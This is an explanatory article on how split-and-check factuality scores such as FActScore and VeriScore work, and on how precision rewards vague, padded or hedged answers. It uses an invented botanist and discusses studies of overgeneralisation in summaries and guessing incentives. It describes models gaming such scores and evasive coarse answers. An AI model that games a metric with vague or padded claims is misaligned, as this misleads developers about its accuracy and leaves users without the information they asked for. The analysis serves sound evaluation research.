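# Vague claims and apparent accuracy in language models: how factuality scores reward saying less, and how to correct them

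## How the factual accuracy of a long answer is scored

A factuality score measures how much of a language model's output is true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that often mixes correct statements with false ones, and developers publish factuality scores to show how often that happens. A one-word answer is easy to score. For an answer of several paragraphs, the usual method is to count its statements and report the share that are correct.

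That share can rise because a model gets more facts right or because it makes vaguer claims. For example, an invented botanist, Agnes Tarrow, was born in 1897 and died in 1971. One chatbot answers that she was born in 1897 and died in 1968. Another answers that she was born in the 19th century and died in the 20th. The first answer scores 50% because one of its two statements is wrong. The second scores 100%, although a reader learns less from it about when Tarrow lived.

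A *claim* (also called an "atomic fact", "atom" or "subclaim") is a short standalone statement that a person or program extracts from an answer and checks separately. It is a *supported claim* if the checker's sources contain evidence for it. *Factual precision* is the fraction of extracted claims that are supported. *Specificity* is how many possibilities a claim rules out. For example, "born in 1897" leaves one possible year, while "born in the 19th century" leaves a hundred. *Informativeness* is how much an answer tells the reader about the question beyond what was already obvious. A very specific claim can still be uninformative, such as the exact height of Ben Nevis in an answer about Tarrow's career.

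### Splitting an answer and checking the pieces

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the procedure that many later scorers adapt. They asked models to write biographies and checked them against English Wikipedia. They checked claims smaller than a sentence because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, and labeling one of those sentences as simply supported or unsupported would have been wrong.

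The procedure is easiest to follow on a short biography. This one is invented, like its subject:

> Agnes Tarrow (1897–1968) came from Dundee and specialised in mosses. She graduated from the University of St Andrews in 1921, collected mosses in Iceland in 1926 and taught at a girls' school in Perth. In 1934 she published a field guide to Scottish mosses, which described 412 species.

The first step is to split the text into claims. A clean split of the Tarrow biography gives ten, among them "Agnes Tarrow came from Dundee" and "Agnes Tarrow graduated in 1921". Min and colleagues used worked examples to prompt InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to do the splitting, and those examples show how much the count depends on the splitter. In one, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Several repeat the same fact with more detail, from he became an astronaut, to he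 became one of the third group of astronauts, to the full statement that includes NASA and 1963. Another of the eight drops the word "back-up" and so makes him the pilot of a mission for which he was the reserve. Newer splitters seem more accurate. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 machine-made claims against the answers they came from and found one that misstated its answer and 13 that made no sense out of context.

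To check each claim, FActScore's automatic version splits Wikipedia into short passages and retrieves five from the person's page. A second language model then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and its reply becomes the label. Suppose the sources on Tarrow confirm seven of the ten claims and contradict the other three: she graduated in 1919, the guide described 238 species, and she died in 1971. The score is the number of confirmed claims divided by the total, so the biography scores 70%.

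In symbols, for an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The bracket is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The average excludes prompts the model declines, so declining carries no penalty.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim weighs the same, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates these assumptions unchanged. Equal weighting matters most here. "Agnes Tarrow published a field guide to Scottish mosses in 1934" and "Agnes Tarrow wrote something" each add one to both the top and bottom of the fraction if the source supports them.

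Min and colleagues first ran the procedure with human annotators on biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine attached, 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Gaps in the source may explain part of the low scores on obscure people, because three of 30 unsupported claims about rare subjects had support elsewhere on the web. Even so, a model that gives specific dates and places is most likely to be wrong when it writes about little-known people.

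When the researchers picked the best variant of the automatic checker for each model, its score came within two percentage points of the human score. Its individual verdicts were less reliable than that suggests, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. When ChatGPT was the checker, most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, and it scored ChatGPT's own biographies at 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from the human annotators.

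### Three answers about Agnes Tarrow

The biography above is answer A. An automatic checker with two labels gives higher scores to two other invented answers to the same request. Answer B covers the same ten points but is vague on each. Answer C repeats answer A word for word and then adds ten obvious truths.

| Claims in answer A | Label | Claims in answer B (all supported) | Claims that answer C adds to A (all supported) |
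|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrow was born in 1897. | Supported | Tarrow was born in the 19th century. | Tarrow was a human being. |
| Tarrow died in 1968. | Not supported | Tarrow died in the 20th century. | Tarrow had a mother. |
| Tarrow came from Dundee. | Supported | Tarrow came from Scotland. | Tarrow was once a child. |
| Tarrow specialised in mosses. | Supported | Tarrow took an interest in plants. | Mosses are plants. |
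| Tarrow studied at the University of St Andrews. | Supported | Tarrow had a higher education. | Universities have students. |
| Tarrow graduated in 1921. | Not supported | Tarrow finished her studies as a young woman. | Tarrow lived on Earth. |
| Tarrow collected mosses in Iceland in 1926. | Supported | Tarrow travelled at some point in her life. | Iceland is an island. |
| Tarrow taught at a girls' school in Perth. | Supported | Tarrow spent some time teaching. | Schools have pupils. |
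| Tarrow published a field guide to Scottish mosses in 1934. | Supported | Tarrow wrote about her subject. | A field guide is a book. |
| The guide described 412 species. | Not supported | Her writing covered a number of species. | Tarrow died after she was born. |

Answer A scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. Answer B scores 10 out of 10, or 100%. Answer C scores 17 out of 20, or 85%.

A reader who wants to know who Tarrow was should prefer A, which gives her field, her university, her expedition and her book. Its three errors matter, especially to someone copying the figures into a reference work, because nothing in the text distinguishes them from the seven correct claims. But B would fit thousands of people. Its claims about her death, her graduation and the guide are true only because they are too vague for the actual year or number to contradict them. The scoring problem is even clearer with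 C, which repeats every error in A and adds no information, yet scores 15 percentage points higher because of its padding.

Human annotators might have caught some of that padding. In the original study they had a third label, "irrelevant", and the published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, where they lower the score. But the label would not have caught everything. One biography of the performer Ylona Garcia correctly mentioned her appearance on the programme *ASAP*, and the annotators marked "ASAP is a TV show" as supported, though it is much the same kind of claim as "Mosses are plants".

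### The warning about answers with few facts

Min and colleagues knew that their score had a blind side. Straight after the definition they wrote that a model which abstains too often, or produces text with fewer facts, may score higher even if nobody wants that behaviour. FActScore measures precision and leaves out recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer manages to include. They advised anyone who reports the score to print two numbers beside it: how often the model declined to answer, and how many claims its answers contained on average. (The software they released also applies a penalty to very short answers.)

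The results show why precision should be reported together with how often a model declines to answer and how many claims it makes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4 declined less often (12% of the time against 16%) and made more claims per biography (61 against 37). Two smaller open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per answer and Vicuna about 46. Alpaca therefore made roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per answer, while Vicuna made roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Which of the two is better depends on how much each error harms the reader, which the precision score doesn't measure.

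Counting claims does not fully solve the problem either. The researchers describe a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A count also cannot separate answer A from answer B, since each has exactly ten claims. The published warning is about answers that make fewer claims and does not address vaguer ones. The choice of task largely hid this second problem, because the researchers say they chose biographies partly for their "specific (not vague) information". The biographies people write are usually specific, but a model under pressure to avoid errors could write vague ones like answer B.

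### The same procedure in current use

Later scorers change some of the steps but mostly keep the same overall method. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE checks each claim with web searches instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and VeriScore extracts only the claims that evidence could verify. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses VeriScore's extraction step, computes precision as FActScore does, and adds a separate recall score.

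Developers use the method on their own models. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the relevant claims in each answer, then check them in batches of ten, using up to three web searches per claim and labeling each one true, false or unsure. The model was told to list only claims whose subject appears in the question or relates to it. That rule would probably exclude "Iceland is an island" from answer C and keep "Tarrow had a mother". OpenAI ran a related grader on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and judged that the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did.

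The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the number of correct claims per answer next to the error rate, which is close to what FActScore recommended. OpenAI's gpt-5-main got 9.6% of its claims wrong, against 12.9% for its predecessor GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims, 5.9 per answer against 6.8. Those averages work out to roughly 0.4 fewer wrong claims per answer and 0.9 fewer correct ones. By the same arithmetic, the larger gpt-5-thinking did better, with about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per answer than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The counts don't show whether the lost correct claims were padding or what the user needed.

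Other announcements give a single figure. When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, VentureBeat reported that its error rate on FActScore had fallen from 9.89% to 2.97%. In May 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant produced "tighter answers" and 52.5% fewer hallucinated (made-up) claims than an earlier model on high-stakes prompts. If every answer shrinks to half its length with no change in precision, the number of wrong claims halves, but the share of claims that are wrong stays the same.

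OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports whether an answer contains any error at all. This measure depends even more on how many claims an answer makes. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is free of error about 77% of the time, and an answer with twenty about 36% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on a test called HalluHard, models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers, with more claims and so more room for error.

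Shorter answers can still be inaccurate, however. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), its answers on a set of health questions became about 12% shorter, while its factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures.

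Scores of this kind can also be used to train a model. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that its behaviour moves towards them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A *reward model* is a separate model that supplies those scores, trained on people's or programs' judgements of which answer is better. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward of this general kind against sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. If factual precision were the reward, the three answers about Agnes Tarrow would receive 0.70, 1.00 and 0.85, and training would push the model towards answers like B.

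## Sorting the ways an answer can say less

Answer B scored 100% by being vague, and answer C beat answer A by padding. An answer can also tell the reader less by hedging, saying things nobody could check, leaving facts out or declining to reply. These don't all affect a score in the same way. The table lists seven forms, each with a sentence that might appear in an answer to "Tell me about Agnes Tarrow". The last column describes a *split-and-check scorer*, meaning any scorer that, like FActScore, splits an answer into claims and reports the share that have support.

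| Form | Example | Test | What the scorer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse claim | "Tarrow wrote about plants." | Is there a more specific claim that would guarantee this one is true? | Counts it as correct |
| Hedged claim | "Tarrow may have studied in Edinburgh." | Would deleting the hedge commit the speaker to more? | Checks it, with or without the hedge |
| Uncheckable claim | "Tarrow's quiet passion lives on in Scottish botany." | Can anyone describe available evidence that would settle it? | Drops it or counts it as unsupported |
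| True but off-topic claim | "Perth stands on the River Tay." | Would someone who asked about Tarrow miss it? | Counts it as correct, unless a relevance filter removes it |
| Repeated claim | "Tarrow was the author of a book." (The answer has already named her field guide.) | Does it follow from something the answer has already said? | Counts it as correct again, unless it removes duplicates |
| Omitted claim | "Tarrow was a botanist from Dundee." (The answer never mentions the field guide.) | Would a well-informed person have included something that is missing? | Never sees the missing claim |
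| Abstention | "I don't know who Agnes Tarrow was." | Does the speaker decline to answer? | Never sees a claim; FActScore leaves the answer out of the average |

A *coarse claim* is a less specific version of another claim, true whenever the specific version is true. A *hedge* is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment, such as "may" or "is thought to". An *uncheckable claim* is a statement that no available evidence could clearly confirm or refute. *Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

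The forms overlap. For example, "Tarrow was the author of a book" is both coarse and repeated. The sorting also depends on the splitter. An answer that mentions the field guide without its date has an omission if the splitter treats "published in 1934" as a separate claim, but a coarser claim if the splitter keeps the date attached to the publication.

The scoring of hedged claims depends even more on the splitter. If the splitter turns the example into "Tarrow studied in Edinburgh", the checker will mark the claim wrong, because she studied at St Andrews, and the speaker gets no credit for hedging. If the splitter keeps the "may", a lenient checker might accept the claim, since few sources list the places where somebody did not study.

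In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should count such warnings separately from confident errors. They group low-confidence answers ("I am not sure but maybe...") with abstentions, because both tell the reader that the model may be wrong. Only 35% of the 91 papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. A published error rate may therefore count hedged answers together with confident errors.

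### Extracting only claims that evidence could settle

How a scorer treats an uncheckable claim depends on its extraction rule. FActScore extracts every claim, and so does SAFE before its filtering step. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) considered this unfair for answers other than biographies, because answers to open questions mix facts with comparisons, examples and hypotheticals. One answer compared the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. A search is unlikely to find evidence for that, so a scorer that extracts it will probably count it against the model.

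They also found that splitting everything can create empty claims. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes". SAFE also split one description of a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, much like the eight about Michael Collins. A model can therefore get credit for repetition that the splitter introduced. SAFE's relevance check could remove some off-topic claims, but Song and colleagues report that it also removed verifiable ones.

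VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*, each of which describes a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it in the real world. For example, it keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, which counts as supported only if the search results support every part. The extractor skips advice, fiction and opinion. It processes each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns such as "she" with names.

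The filter largely works as intended. Three people compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's, choosing the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, but only 0.03 per sentence in its stories, or about one in a typical story of 34 sentences.

A mostly uncheckable answer can score high or low under this rule, depending on which sentences the scorer extracts as claims. Suppose answer D has ten sentences about Tarrow. Nine resemble "Tarrow's quiet passion lives on in Scottish botany", and the tenth is "Tarrow came from Dundee." A scorer that extracts all ten and finds no evidence for the nine gives D a precision of 10%. VeriScore's extraction rule drops the nine and leaves only the correct claim about Dundee, so D's precision is 100%.

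VeriScore's final score avoids this result because it also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains. The target for biographies in the original tests was 26. Answer D has one, so its recall is 1/26, or about 4%, and its combined score is about 7%. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. But anyone who uses the extraction rule and reports only precision would give Answer D a perfect score.

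The rule also doesn't filter out coarse claims. "Tarrow was born in the 19th century" describes a state that evidence can verify, so VeriScore extracts it and counts it as correct.

Some very vague sentences pass the filter too. VeriScore extracted "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape" and then marked it unsupported. This lowers the score because VeriScore treats claims with inconclusive evidence the same as claims the evidence contradicts. When annotators checked 320 extracted claims, the search results contradicted only nine and were inconclusive on 135. Most claims that VeriScore counts against a model may therefore be unproven rather than false.

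A claim can be inconclusive because it is too general. One example mentioned a 2019 systematic review in a named journal without identifying the review. But specific claims can also be inconclusive. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and Song and colleagues searched extensively without finding evidence either way. They also found that claims linking several facts often failed because no search result stated the connection. So an answer that explains why something happened may score worse than one that lists encyclopedia-style facts, even if the explanation is more useful.

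### When less detail makes a bigger claim

Some sentences look like coarse claims because they leave out detail, but they claim more than the original. Suppose a trial found that adults with obesity who took 10 mg of a drug every week for a year lost more weight than adults who took a placebo. A model summarises this as "The drug reduces weight." Readers can take that summary to cover other doses, other people and longer periods.

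The test for a coarse claim separates the two cases. If Tarrow was born in 1897, she must have been born in the 19th century. But the trial result could be true even if the drug did nothing for people without obesity, or stopped working after a year. Removing 1897 weakens the claim because the year is a detail of one event, while removing the dose and the population strengthens the claim because they are limits on a general statement. Removing such limits is *overgeneralisation*, and its main problem is that the evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim, rather than that the claim is vague.

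Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models do this. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes:

- a finding about particular people became a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "many" or "75%" in front of it
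- a result in the past tense moved into the present
- a description became a recommendation

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original authors concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in that group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. A doctor or patient could easily take the summary as a general endorsement.

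Across all ten models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad conclusion were also nearly five times as high in three models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The last tests took place in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts but did not check whether the broader conclusions were true, so these figures measure faithfulness to the source, not factual error.

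Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. The researchers suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to, but they didn't test that explanation.

A factuality score could easily miss the problem. As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, a generic such as "children like sweets" can refer to some, most or all children. A checker with the weight-loss trial among its sources might accept "The drug reduces weight" because the drug reduced weight in some people. The sentence would still mislead a reader who takes it to be about most people.

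### Weak evidence and empty hedges

Adding a hedge doesn't necessarily fix an overgeneralisation. Many of the broad claims in the summaries included words such as "suggests" or "may". Peters and Chin-Yee still count these claims as a problem, because the original researchers may have avoided the broader claim when they lacked evidence for it.

"May cause" is difficult to judge from the wording alone. Almost nothing could refute "This drug may cause headaches." Even if a large trial finds no increase in headaches, the drug may still cause them in a few people outside the trial. But the same sentence is a fair summary if two small studies found a link and a third did not.

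One useful test is whether the writer would choose different words if the evidence were stronger or weaker. A writer who says "may cause" after a single case report and also after ten large trials tells the reader nothing about the strength of the evidence. "Two small studies found more headaches among people taking the drug, and a third found no difference" is better because it explains the doubt and a reader can check it.

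### Honest coarseness and evasion

Whether a coarse claim is honest depends partly on what the speaker knows. Suppose two archivists are asked when Tarrow was born. One has only an undated school photograph from the 1900s and says "in the 19th century, probably." The other has her birth certificate but gives the same reply to avoid being caught in a mistake. A split-and-check scorer gives both the same mark, although the first reported all that the evidence allows and the second withheld the answer.

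A speaker doesn't have to say everything they know. If someone only wants to know whether Tarrow was born in Victorian times, "the 19th century" may be close enough, even if the speaker knows the exact year. A coarse answer becomes evasive when the speaker knows the detail, can see that the listener wants it, and leaves it out for self-protection.

Finding out what a language model knows is harder, but asking again can help. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and reworded each one without adding hints. They treated the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer. About ten rewordings were enough to give fairly stable results.

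A similar test could work for coarse answers. A tester could ask for Tarrow's year of birth in ten different ways. If the model replies "1897" nearly every time, it probably had a more specific answer available when it wrote "the 19th century". If it gives ten different years, the coarse answer better reflected the information it had. The test can miss information that another wording would have brought out, and a single correct year might be a lucky guess.

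### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant, but it treats deliberately vague or noncommittal answers as a fault when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people. This would rule out a reply like the second archivist's if the motive were to avoid an argument, but it would allow one like the first archivist's.

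OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote on October 29, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI now asks models to be transparent about what they know and don't know. The October 2025 version already listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025), and in August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

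The October 2026 rewrite also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this because it thinks the form of an answer should depend on the user's preferences, language and culture. Some firmer rules remain. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it expects them to like it. That rule is close to Anthropic's objection to placating people, although it concerns slanted answers more than vague ones.

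OpenAI has also treated needless hedging as a fault in its products. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", so the update aimed to correct both excessive caution and excessive certainty. Simply training a model to hedge less could fix the caveats but make the overconfidence worse. The written rules are also aims, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec.

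## Why a score based only on precision rewards vague answers

Developers also compare models by their scores, and a score can favour the vague answers that their written rules discourage. The argument that factual precision does this has four premises:

1. A coarse claim is at least as likely to be true as the specific claim it comes from.
2. Precision gives every supported claim the same credit, however little the claim says.
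3. Adding a claim raises expected precision whenever the new claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer.
4. A model that developers train or select on the score will move towards coarse and obvious claims, if it can tell which claims are safe.

The first three are mostly arithmetic. The last is a prediction about how models behave, so it needs evidence.

### Coarse claims are safer

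Suppose a model has seen only a few passing references to Agnes Tarrow and is unsure when she was born. The table gives an invented probability for each claim the model could make.

| Claim | Days it leaves open | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrow was born on 4 May 1897. | 1 | 0.40 |
| Tarrow was born in 1897. | 365 | 0.60 |
| Tarrow was born in the 1890s. | 3,652 | 0.90 |
| Tarrow was born in the 19th century. | 36,524 | 0.99 |

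Making a claim coarser can never make it less likely to be true, whatever the exact figures. The claim about 1897, for example, covers 4 May and every other day that year.

This guarantee covers whether a claim is true, but the score depends on whether a checker finds support for it. A source that gives the date 4 May 1897 supports "the 19th century" only if the checker infers the century from the date. That inference is easy, but vaguer claims can be harder to confirm. VeriScore, for example, marked the sentence about Germany's "competitive edge" as unsupported. The safest claims for a model are therefore broad but still easy to look up, such as a century or a country.

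### Every supported claim earns the same credit

The expected precision of an answer with a single claim is the probability that the claim is right. "Tarrow was born on 4 May 1897" has an expected score of 0.40, and "Tarrow was born in the 19th century" has an expected score of 0.99, the highest of the four. "Tarrow was born" would score even higher.

This comparison may understate the precision of the exact date, because a splitter can extract several claims from one specific sentence, as FActScore's did with the sentence about Michael Collins. If a splitter extracted all four claims in the table from "Tarrow was born on 4 May 1897", the expected number of supported claims would be 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.99 = 2.89, and expected precision would be 2.89/4, or about 0.72. That is much higher than the 0.40 for the exact date alone, but still well below the 0.99 for the vaguest claim. If the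 score were the number of supported claims, the exact date would score higher, by 2.89 to 0.99.

A model with this little knowledge ought to be vague, and "in the 1890s" is probably a better answer than a date with a 40% chance of being right. But precision rises by another nine percentage points if the model names only the century, even though that answer allows ten times as many possible dates.

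The incentive to answer vaguely is weaker when the model is more likely to get the specific answer right. If it had a 99% chance of naming the exact day correctly, giving only the century could raise its expected precision by at most one percentage point.

### When an extra claim raises the score

Suppose an answer has $n$ claims, of which $s$ have support, so its precision is $p = s/n$. The model adds one more claim, which has probability $q$ of being supported. The answer now has $n+1$ claims and an expected $s+q$ supported ones, so expected precision changes by

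$$\frac{s+q}{n+1}-\frac{s}{n}=\frac{nq-s}{n(n+1)}=\frac{q-p}{n+1}$$

The change is positive whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. Similarly, a new pupil raises a class average only by scoring above it.

"Tarrow was a human being" is certain to be right, so adding it to answer A raises precision from 70% to 8/11, or about 73%. Ten such additions produce answer C, which scores 85%. Each addition helps less than the one before, but the score keeps rising. Fifty in total would raise it to 95%, and 290 would raise it to 99%, without correcting any of the three errors.

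The formula also discourages claims that a reader might want. An answer's expected precision is the average of its claims' probabilities of being right, so adding a claim with a below-average probability lowers it. Suppose the model is 65% sure that Tarrow discovered a new species of moss. Adding that claim to answer A would slightly lower its expected precision from 70%. If an answer's expected precision is already 95%, even a claim with a 90% chance of being right lowers it. Removing the least certain claims raises it, and no answer can have a higher expected precision than one that consists only of the safest claim.

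Relevance filters, duplicate removal and VeriScore's combined score offer some defence, but none of them would do much against answer B, which makes ten different, relevant claims about Tarrow. The next section describes experiments that use deliberately empty answers to test how well such defences work.

### Can a model tell which claims are safe?

The arithmetic shows which answers would score well, but a model might not be able to find them. If it is equally confident about everything it writes, it can't pick out the risky claims to drop.

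Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore study and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their checker looked for support for each claim on a Wikipedia page, then searched Google if it found none. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 test claims, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

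Longer answers were less precise. In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

This is consistent with answer C's gain from being longer, because C added certainties, while GPT-4o added facts that could be wrong. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the first 100 words of a long biography are as precise as a short one, then the other 400 words were about 89.5% precise. That is below the 94.5% precision of the first 100 words, so the formula predicts that overall precision will fall.

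Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the decline:

- *Error propagation*: an early mistake leads to later ones.
- *Long context*: the model becomes less accurate as it has more of its own text to take into account.
- *Facts exhaustion*: the model uses its most reliable knowledge first, then has to add details it is less sure of.

They tested error propagation in two ways. First, they checked whether unsupported claims came in clusters. A claim straight after an unsupported one was slightly more likely to be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but claims further apart showed no such effect. Second, they put a mistake in the opening sentence of a biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue it. The mistake did not lower the precision of the rest of the biography, which was 91.2% after a false opening and 90.8% after the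 original one.

In a test of the effect of long context, GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life or personal life, at various lengths, and then wrote 200 words about the person's career. Only the career part was checked, and its precision stayed at about 92% to 93% however much text came before it.

The last test compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. The researchers combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. The two-topic answers were between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points more precise. For early life and career, for example, precision was 88.3% with two topics per answer and 86.0% with one. Total length was the same, so precision seems to depend on how much the model has to write about each topic. This supports facts exhaustion, the only explanation the tests did not rule out.

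One of their examples is the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. In a 100-word answer, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In a 200-word answer, it gave the year as 2009, which the researchers mark as wrong.

These results suggest that GPT-4o's safer claims tend to come first, but they don't show that the model has an internal estimate of which claims are safe. Well-known facts may come first because biographies in the training data usually begin with them, and the model may get them right more often because they appear more often in that data. The experiments used only one model, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine its knowledge directly.

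*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites some more direct evidence from research in which larger models were reasonably well *calibrated* on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. But judging a ready-made option may be easier than judging each claim in a biography while writing it.

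A model could also raise its precision with very little self-knowledge, so the fourth premise assumes less than it appears to. In the test that altered the opening sentence, GPT-4o's original first sentences were 97.1% precise, compared with 90.8% for everything after them. A model that learned to stop early would therefore score higher even if it couldn't tell a safe claim from a risky one. Replacing a year with the century it falls in also can't make a true claim false, whatever the model knows. Only training experiments, which a later section covers, can show whether models learn these habits.

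### When a specific guess scores higher

Other scoring rules have the opposite effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the best strategy however unsure the model is. They compare this to students who bluff in exams, writing "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would be more honest.

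Suppose a test requires Tarrow's exact date of birth. "4 May 1897" has the lowest expected precision of the three answers, but it is the only one that can earn a point, with an expected score of 0.40. "In 1897" and "in the 19th century" score zero because neither gives the exact date.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing something made up.

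Their proposed remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.5, an error loses 1 point. The guess "4 May 1897" then has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the model should say "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 3 points.

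But an error penalty discourages vagueness only if the grader does not accept vague answers. If any true answer earns a full point, the penalty increases the advantage of vague claims, as the table shows.

| Answer | Expected precision | Any true answer earns a point, errors cost 1 | Only the exact date earns a point, errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1897 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1897 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
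| The 1890s | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The 19th century | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| I don't know | No score | 0 | 0 |

On precision alone, an answer that gives the century scores 0.59 higher than one that gives the exact date. With a penalty for errors, the gap doubles to 1.18. So how strongly a score favours vague or specific answers depends on which answers the grader accepts as well as on the size of the penalty for errors.

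Kalai and colleagues describe a better aim, which is for the model to give the most useful answer in which it is at least $t$ confident. Asked when Tarrow was born, the model would probably give the year at a threshold of 0.5 and the decade at 0.75. But their scoring rule doesn't measure usefulness, and they note that it leaves out other ways of showing uncertainty, such as hedging and omitting details.

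Their framework also treats biographies differently from short questions. They suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehoods, although they say it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. By the simpler definition, answer B is correct and answer A is an error. A developer who tested short answers for accuracy and biographies for errors might therefore encourage guessing in short answers and vagueness in biographies.

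*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tests the argument on newer models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy was slightly lower.

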